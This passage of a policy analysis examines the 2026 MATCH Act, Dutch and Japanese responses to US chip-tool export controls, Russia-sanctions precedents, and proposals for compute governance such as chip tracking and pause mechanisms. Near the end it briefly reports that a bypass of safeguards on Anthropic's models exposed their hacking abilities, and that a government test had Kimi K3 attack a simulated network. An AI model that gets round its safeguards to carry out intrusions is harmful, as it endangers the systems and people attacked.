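- require an American licence for servicing at the covered Chinese plants, with a policy of refusing it
- prohibit the ally's companies from supplying the covered buyers

To extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines, the department could use the foreign direct product rule, claim jurisdiction over machines with any American content, or restrict the American components that go into them. The last option would be powerful against ASML, whose machines use American light sources.

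The bill sets a 150-day deadline for a certificate but none for these regulations, so an administration that disliked the law could delay them. The sponsors' account differs from the bill on another point. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says that American controls will follow if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" within 150 days. Under the bill, progress only makes an ally eligible for the 90-day waiver, and the ally must have its own controls in force to avoid American ones.

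The United States could lift its controls for an ally that later matched them. If the ally then weakened its rules, Commerce would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of a finding that it had done so. Officials would also review the list of tools every year, so an ally whose controls matched the list in 2027 could fall behind in 2028.

### Could the allies meet the deadline?

In 2023 Japan took 177 days and the Netherlands 217 to bring rules into force after the understanding. Neither would have met a 150-day deadline, though both would have been in time with the waiver. But those counts start from an agreement in principle, while the bill's 150 days would also have to cover any remaining negotiation. The Dutch took 457 days from the earliest American request that can be dated.

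The later rounds make the 150-day deadline look more realistic for list entries. In September 2024 the Dutch published an order and brought it into force the next day, and they took 120 days to follow the American rule of December 2024. Japan has less time to spare. In 2025 it took 117 days to bring a rule into force after publishing the draft. At that pace, it would have 33 days to agree on a text and write it. It could save time by shortening the notice it gives exporters.

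The allies might not need a new rule for immersion scanners. The models that ASML has been selling to China are already on Dutch or EU control lists, and Japan has controlled immersion scanners since 2023, so the Dutch and Japanese governments could refuse export licences. The Dutch have done so for the newest models since 2024 without announcing a ban, and the bill accepts "policies that have the same practical effect" as formal controls.

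Controlling servicing and sales to named buyers is much harder, because the allies would need new kinds of control, not just new entries on their control lists. Japan may be able to act faster than the Netherlands if its government chooses to, since CISTEC, its trade security body, thought existing law would allow a list of dangerous buyers.

### From committee to the defence bill

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House version on 2 April. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists ten original cosponsors, five from each party. A draft dated 27 March, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), has the same 150-day deadline for American regulations. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended substitute by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. The committee considered a large batch of export control bills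 that day, and its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) calls the session the largest of its kind in the history of Congress.

Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century and which a president must accept or veto as a whole. By mid-July, senators planned to add it to their version together with two bills on AI chips, according to a press report reposted in Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). China objected at once. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the plan as a new escalation in the US-China rivalry. In late August, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders demanding that they keep the bills in the defense bill.

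On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and says House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. On 7 December the MATCH Act was still not law, and Congress expected to vote on the defence package before its holiday recess.

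By then, negotiators had softened an important provision so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The April text also required a licence, but with a policy of refusing every application, which the change presumably removes. The effect would depend on how the Commerce Department used its new discretion. The change would also put ASML back under two licensing systems, as it was before September 2024.

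### The Dutch and European response

Dutch members of parliament took up the bill within days. Hoogeveen, of the right-wing party JA21, sent written questions about the consequences for ASML on 10 April, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, replied on 12 May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Sjoerdsma had himself questioned the government about its talks with Washington in December 2022, when he was a member of parliament. According to ChinaTalk, he has told parliament in letters that the Netherlands opposes the bill's reach beyond American borders because each country should be responsible for its own export controls.

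In June Sjoerdsma discussed the bill in Washington with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and members of Congress, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. It was the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short time. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that he seemed mainly irritated after the meeting. The quarrel was already more public than the one in 2022, when Schreinemacher would not tell parliament what an American official had asked her.

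The Dutch government sharpened its language in November, as the defence bill neared completion. On 18 November it formally rejected the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty and economic harm (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's China sales was unacceptable between partners (relayed in Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November the cabinet said that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026). The next day Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

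Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, which made sense because the demand came from Congress and the White House had disowned it. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026), dated 3 December, notes that the Dutch parliament rarely communicates so directly with another country's legislature. The following day, Jetten announced a letter from the cabinet (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reported on 7 December that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

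The Dutch also sought European support, which Schreinemacher had been willing to go without in 2022. DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* describes the government as taking its case against the bill to Brussels. The European Commission and the member states' trade ministers publicly criticised the bill. According to 葉, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies must negotiate export controls rather than impose them on one another. Germany also had a stake because German firms supply the optics in ASML's scanners and the bill also covers components.

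Some Dutch politicians called for European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Europe's strongest leverage would be ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, which every maker of the most advanced chips needs. But withholding those machines from American customers would damage ASML's own business while it was losing sales in China.

### What the bill means for Japan

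The bill would affect a wider range of Japanese products than Dutch ones. In the Netherlands, it would mainly affect ASML's immersion scanners and their maintenance. In Japan, it would affect Nikon's immersion scanners and much of what Tokyo Electron makes, including etching and deposition tools. Canon, which makes older types of lithography machines, would be affected mainly through the ban on sales to named buyers, because two of them, SMIC and Hua Hong, also make many ordinary chips. In an endorsement that the bill's sponsors published, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China and the Netherlands' largest.

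The sponsors' complaint about backfilling also fits Japan better than the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese companies grew while its American competitors' sales to them shrank, whereas American firms lose no scanner sales when ASML sells to SMIC.

In 2023 CISTEC objected less to strict controls than to how the Americans had introduced them, so Japanese industry might accept some of the MATCH Act's substance if it came from METI after joint talks. METI also has a commercial reason to want equal rules.

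Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to avoid a public fight with Washington, because it depends on both American protection and Chinese trade, and openly taking either side would hurt it. Japan changed its export law under American pressure after the Toshiba Machine affair, but in that case a Japanese company had broken rules the allies had already agreed on. In 2026 Congress was asking Japan to adopt rules it had never accepted.

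A common Dutch and Japanese position would make the threat harder to carry out, because Washington would have to impose its law on two allies at once. Dutch members of parliament had this in mind when they asked how the government was working with other affected allies. Sjoerdsma (2026) replied on 15 June in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*. But the bill has officials certify each country separately, so Washington could settle with one and leave the other isolated. Nikon sells so few immersion machines that Japan would lose little by giving up that trade, and a Japanese concession on scanners would put pressure on the Dutch.

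### The arguments on each side

The sponsors argue that American companies lose business because they obey stricter rules than their foreign competitors. Ricketts also complains of a "patchwork" of controls that Chinese buyers evade through front companies, so the bill would control sales of the main tools to all of China. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who endorsed the bill, says foreign suppliers "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". The two parties presented the complaint differently. The Republican sponsor's statement uses the phrase "Allied Asymmetry" and describes Commerce as acting "unilaterally". Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* is nearly identical but uses "multilateral gaps" instead and omits "unilaterally".

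The charge that the allies are slow is only partly right, because they controlled the newest immersion scanners and several other kinds of tool before the United States did. But on servicing, named buyers and supplies for Chinese toolmakers, they had not acted in more than three years, and nothing suggests they were about to. Supporters of the bill can reasonably say that the United States had already tried waiting on those issues.

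The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides. The sponsors answer that an ally can avoid American controls by adopting its own, and the bill calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best path. But the bill offers no incentives and only requires officials to outline some in a briefing after 90 days. An ally that must either adopt a rule or have Washington enforce it controls little more than how the rule is administered. The Dutch accepted such a choice in 2024, when they put the older scanners on their own control list to end American licensing, though they could still decide each application themselves. The MATCH Act would not allow that.

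ASML also has a lot of money at stake. It expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, roughly half the share of 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JP Morgan estimated that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. A loss of that size would hurt the company but not threaten its survival.

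ASML also argues that a ban would defeat its own purpose by speeding up Chinese development of the same tools. 快科技 reports that the company has called the bill a terrible idea. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replies that China will probably be unable to make these tools for years. Chinese toolmakers' slow progress with immersion machines supports Mast's view for the near term.

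The two claims concern different periods and could both be true. Toolmakers keep full-time staff at advanced plants to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and some experts think the machines could stop working within a year without them. They might last longer, because China has stockpiled spare parts. Still, a servicing ban would almost certainly reduce China's output of advanced chips within a few years, but it would also give every Chinese plant a strong reason to try domestic tools. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much a lead in those years matters. The sponsors value it highly because they see AI as transforming the military balance.

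The bill's test of whether China can make a comparable tool is flawed because it is fixed to the day the law was enacted. If Chinese companies later produced a good immersion scanner, China would still count as unable to make one, and immersion machines would stay on the list anyway because they have a separate entry. ASML could then remain shut out of the Chinese market even though its absence no longer limited Chinese chipmakers.

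### Does a deadline speed up agreement?

The closest precedent for the bill's method is the American rule of October 2023 on the older scanners. The Dutch matched it, but only after 295 days. When the United States exempted the allies in advance in December 2024, they took 120 and 177 days to match its new controls. Experience may explain part of the improvement, but the United States also applied less open pressure in the faster round.

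The MATCH Act has been a public threat for 249 days, from 2 April to 7 December 2026, which is longer than its own deadline with the full waiver. Over that period, Washington made the main visible concession, on servicing. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bill that may never pass is a weak threat, and the real pressure would start when the president signed it. But the long warning has also given Chinese chipmakers time to order machines and spare parts. The waiver clause would require officials to tell Congress what they have done to prevent such stockpiling.

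Publicity may do more harm than the deadline. The 2023 understanding worked partly because allied ministers could describe their rules as national decisions aimed at nobody. A cabinet that has told voters it will not take orders from Washington would find it humiliating to adopt such rules in 2027, even if it thought they were justified.

A quiet settlement is still possible. The Dutch and Japanese governments could use their existing laws to refuse licences for immersion scanners and many service parts, and American officials could certify that this has the same practical effect. Those officials would have to take their word for it, because both governments keep licence decisions confidential. The White House might welcome the arrangement because it never wanted the bill, but Congress would receive a report every year and could object.

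American law can probably stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from making a sale, because both companies depend on American technology, but it cannot make Dutch and Japanese officials share what they know about Chinese customers or help write the thresholds for the next generation of tools. The United States had that help in the 2025 round. If the threat succeeds, it will probably tighten controls on today's machines sooner than negotiation would have, but also slow cooperation on the machines that come after them.

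## What the case shows about coordinating on AI inputs

Optimists can infer from the 2023 rules that a few governments might act just as fast on other inputs to AI, such as finished chips or access to data centres, once they saw a serious enough danger. The three governments restricted machines that every advanced chipmaker needs, and they finished within a year of the American rule, without a treaty, a secretariat or a vote in any legislature.

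By 2025 the Netherlands and Japan needed only four to six months to match an American rule, so the first round of coordination was not a fluke. But the three countries worked under unusually good conditions, and they never had to settle the hardest questions that an agreement to limit AI development would raise.

### Conditions that helped

Two allies were enough because the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make nearly all immersion scanners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

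The supply of trained AI models is much less concentrated. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can run independently, so allied exporters cannot withhold it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

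Japanese and Dutch ministers also already had the power to add machines to a control list. They have not matched the American controls on services and named buyers, partly because they lack the legal power to do so. A restriction that needs a new statute would probably take longer than any of the delays in the chip-tool rounds. CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* describes the allies' differing systems of government as a key obstacle, because the American executive can impose controls quickly and alone.

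The governments were also prepared, because they had discussed lithography for years before the American rule. A group without that preparation, working on a technology its officials did not yet know how to describe, should expect to take longer still.

American leverage helped most when Washington did not openly threaten to use it. When Congress made such a threat in 2026 through the MATCH Act, other governments backed the Dutch in opposing the bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden did so at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had joined by video.

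CoCom, the Cold War export control body, had similar trouble. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws lessons from it for the controls on China. CoCom's members had highly favourable conditions for working together, yet they mistrusted one another and some broke the rules. The paper recounts that Washington, frustrated with poor enforcement, applied its own law to its allies, which caused political crises.

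The Dutch object to being compelled but are still willing to cooperate. On 23 June 2026 their trade minister, Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains. He signed in Washington, in the same week that his government was lobbying there against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). For AI more broadly, the United States holds most of the leverage, so the chip-tool rounds are no evidence that a small group of countries could restrain American AI companies against the American government's wishes.

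Secrecy and China's absence from the talks made the diplomacy easier. China could object to the rules but, unlike Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement, could not block them.

### The controls on Russia

The export controls on Russia show what a larger group can do quickly. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and American controls took effect the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022) describes a policy of denial for items including semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment, lasers and sensors. The bureau also used the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad.

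It initially exempted 32 countries from that rule: the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea joined them on 10 March, according to National Law Review's *BIS Amends Export Administration Regulations*. On 8 April, 43 days after the invasion, the addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland brought the total to 37 partners (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland*, 2022).

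These 43 days are not strictly comparable with an alignment lag, because a country could qualify for the exemption by committing to adopt similar controls. But the main allies acted at once. The Council of the European Union adopted its export ban on 25 February, and Japan made its announcement the same day, according to JIIA (2022), a Japanese research institute. The Netherlands and Japan both belonged to this coalition, so slow administration cannot be the main reason they later took 329 and 289 days, respectively, to match an American rule on chip tools.

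Much of the work came before Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States and the EU had set up a joint working group on export controls in September 2021 (Kendler 2022, *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). By mid-November, officials from the White House and three departments were working intensively to persuade allies, according to ABC 17 News. In February, Kendler, then an assistant commerce secretary, travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin with Treasury colleagues to settle the details. About 100 days passed between mid-November and the invasion. The Dutch took more than four times as long to get from the first dated request on immersion scanners to a binding rule.

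European governments were reluctant at first because the controls would cost their companies several billion dollars a year. When talks stalled, American negotiators put Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, on the phone. She told her counterparts that once the body bags started coming out of Ukraine, "you're not going to want to be a holdout". Boak (2022), in *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*, reports that they all signed on before the invasion, and that Raimondo attributed the speed to the threat of an imminent attack.

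The threat of a Russian invasion set a deadline that no ally could postpone. It also let governments agree to restrictions that would hurt their companies only if Russia invaded. *Statement by Daleep Singh* (Singh 2023), a former White House official's testimony to the Senate, makes clear that the aim before the invasion was deterrence. If it had worked, European companies would have kept their sales. In the chip-tool talks, by contrast, ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose business as soon as their governments acted.

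Russia's invasion then removed objections that planning had not. American officials had avoided discussing a freeze on the Russian central bank's assets in the earlier talks because they feared that Russia would move its money. They proposed the freeze only after the invasion, and the Europeans agreed almost immediately. Nobody had spent months preparing them for it, so the shock of the war must explain much of their speed.

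Existing legal powers helped here too. The EU imposed its ban by amending a July 2014 sanctions regulation that already prohibited sales of dual-use goods to the Russian military. The United States also had leverage, because allies that adopted similar controls were exempt from the American ones (CNAS 2022). But it depended heavily on those allies, since by Kendler's figures it supplied only about 5% of Russia's imports, while the whole coalition supplied about 50%.

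In her August 2022 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weinstein, 2022), Georgetown University researcher Emily Weinstein called the success against Russia "unique to this scenario" and thought a similar approach to China unlikely unless it invaded Taiwan. Five months later, the Dutch and Japanese agreed to restrict chip tools, although China had not invaded Taiwan. But they chose only a few kinds of machine, named no target and promised no general policy of refusal, so she was right about the scale.

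### Group size, urgency and speed

The table sets the first chip-tool round beside the Russia controls and the attempt to list chip tools in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

| | Chip tools, first round | Controls on Russia | Chip tools in Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 3 | 38, including the United States | 42 |
| Result | Both allied rules in force after 329 days | 37 partners committed after 43 days | No listing by the end of 2025 |
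| Source of urgency | Chinese stockpiling | An invasion | None shared by all members |
| Who could block it | Each supplier, for its own exports | Nobody, for the coalition as a whole | Any member, including Russia |

A group evidently does not have to be small to act quickly, since 38 governments acted on Russia faster than the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did on semiconductors. Most of the 38 also belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so many of the same officials were acting on Russia within days while Wassenaar proposals stalled. One difference is that countries could join the Russia coalition one at a time, so South Korea's later entry did not hold up Japan.

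The consensus rule is only part of the explanation, though. EU sanctions also require unanimity, and all 27 members agreed to them in February 2022. A consensus rule blocks action when a member wants the measure to fail, and Russia had strong reasons to want that in Wassenaar. A group's membership seems to matter more than its size.

Small groups still have an advantage when few countries make the item. Three governments could control exports of nearly all lithography machines, while no three could have cut Russia off from ordinary computers and sensors. A small group can also keep its discussions private. But these advantages were not enough to make the chip-tool group fast, and the Russia coalition acted quickly even though the items had many suppliers and its discussions were not completely secret.

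Three cases are too few to separate the causes, because too much differs between them. The Russia controls responded to an invasion, but they also built on years of sanctions and spread their costs across many industries, whereas the losses in the chip-tool case fell heavily on a few companies. All three cases also became public, while quiet requests that allies refused may never have been reported, so the sample probably makes coordination look easier than it is.

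The chip-tool rounds provide better evidence about preparation. The same three governments cut their lags sharply in 2025 without an invasion or a change in membership, probably because they had prepared more. Preparation can thus replace some of the urgency that an invasion creates, at least for another round of familiar controls.

An agreement reached quickly may not last. Lind and Mastanduno find that control regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. The chip-tool lists grew over the later rounds, and by 2026 members of Congress wanted the allies to restrict repairs and ordinary components too. The Russia coalition had limits from the start. Singh conceded that a sizeable share of the G20 had hesitated to join.

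### What the three governments did not need

An exporting country enforces export controls at its own border, so the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did not need China's consent. The Dutch government, for example, can keep a lithography scanner in the Netherlands even if China objects. China retaliated with controls on gallium and germanium, but it could not stop the three countries' rules from taking effect.

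The governments also had no formal verification. The Netherlands and Japan kept their licence decisions confidential, and no inspectors checked them. This was tolerable because a member that cheated would mainly gain sales, and customs data would show any large trade in scanners. Still, trust had weakened by 2026. American sponsors of the MATCH Act complained of backfilling, while EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič insisted that "there is no leakage", according to Xinhua. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the licence records.

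Most importantly for AI, no member had to limit its own development. ASML and Tokyo Electron lost some customers, but chipmakers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could still buy the best machines, and American AI companies could still buy the best chips. Washington wanted as large a lead over China as possible, so the controls were part of a race and offer little evidence about whether the leading country would agree to slow down.

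### Why an agreement with China is a different problem

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what mutual restraint might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. In their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI until developers could do so safely.

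The agreement would ban training any model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal. Governments would have to find and monitor existing AI chips. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Members would also ban some research on better algorithms.

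An export control gives the Dutch whatever security comes from withholding a scanner, even if China promises nothing in return. Under mutual restraint, however, each side gives up progress and gains only if the other does the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China alone might hold for a couple of years before another country caught up. They therefore want the agreement to cover every country, with verification central to it.

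Secrecy, which helped in January 2023, would then become a problem. Each party would need to show that it had no hidden training project, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an unpublished American assurance. The parties would also have to let inspectors near some of their most valuable commercial and military technology. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model inspection rules.

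The United States would lose most of its leverage too. It can offer an ally an exemption from the foreign direct product rule, but the rule exists largely to restrict China. Relaxing the chip controls might be a useful concession in talks, and Belfield thinks this could happen if China gave verifiable assurances. But he also lists Chinese objections to the controls among the reasons China would probably stay out of an international AI agency, so the controls could also discourage China from bargaining. So far, China has retaliated against the controls and no such deal has been made.

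None of this makes an agreement with China impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements in the early 1970s, when each relied on its own satellites and intelligence to check on the other. Those agreements are a better precedent for mutual limits on AI than export controls coordinated among allies, because the parties were rivals and each had to accept limits on itself.

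### Proposals that build on the chip controls

Writers on AI governance have treated the chip controls mainly as a source of bargaining power. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A separate international agency would set safety and security standards for the most capable AI. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

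The agreement would grow in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check that no chips had gone missing, and later chips might have built-in features to confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last stage. Belfield warns that building such institutions "may take years or decades".

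The chip-tool history supports one of Belfield's assumptions, that a handful of allied countries can control the supply. It gives less support to another. He thought the allies took part because they shared American concerns about China and valued their alliance with Washington. Those motives got machines onto control lists, but they never produced a common policy on when to refuse a licence. The Secure Chips Agreement would depend on such a policy, applied to buyers in friendly and hostile countries alike. The United States would also have to follow it, and by 2026 it was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. A country that can buy good chips from outside the agreement has less reason to accept inspections to get them.

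Other writers would use export controls to help stop dangerous training altogether. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines trade restrictions with limits built into chips and a system for tracking the chips. They argue that the plan would fail without any one of the three. Export controls alone would leave the exporting countries free to train whatever they liked.

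The built-in limits are the least developed part. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking or restricting computing power. Export controls are already in use, and inspectors can already visit data centres. But three of the mechanisms most useful for a treaty still need research:

- circuits that count a chip's calculations
- cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model
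- switches that disable a chip without a valid licence

Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a chip-based meter, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

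Ansari thinks a treaty could do without tamper-proof chips. It might be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find, since even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. Software that analyses power and network use can also identify AI training with 95% accuracy, though researchers have tested this only where the operator was not trying to hide it. An early agreement could therefore start with inspectors and electricity records, but it would require far more access than the chip-tool controls have.

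Both approaches become less effective as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Companies have also begun training smaller models across several sites instead of in one large data centre. Export controls depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated, which Ansari warns may not last.

### Tools, chips and access

Restrictions on chipmaking tools work over years, because Chinese plants can keep making chips with the scanners they already have. If governments waited for an AI emergency before restricting tools, the restrictions would be almost no help during that emergency.

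Restrictions on finished AI chips affect developers sooner. Belfield argues that these chips are hard to stockpile because new generations outperform them within years or even months, so a developer must keep buying to stay at the frontier. Its existing chips keep working, however, and it can partly make up for their lower performance by using more of them.

Access to an AI service can disappear almost immediately. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the department reportedly acted because of a way to bypass the safeguards that exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Officials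 relaxed the rule for some trusted partners on 26 June, and foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The episode lasted 19 days, less than the 30 days Japan allowed for public comments on its first chip-tool rule. But only one government acted, on one of its own companies, and at first it made no exception for allies. The episode is therefore evidence of how quickly a state can cut off a service it controls, but not of how quickly several states can agree to do so.

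These differences matter because AI may advance quickly. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, and think much more capable systems could follow within months or a few years. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If the shorter forecasts are right, a lag of 120 to 329 days could use up much of the time available, and new safeguards inside chips would probably arrive too late. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they are a reason to prepare rules and legal powers in advance.

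Fast unilateral action gives allies a reason not to depend on the country that took it. After the June letter, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If allies developed their own AI services or chipmaking parts, the United States would have less leverage the next time it wanted them to act together.
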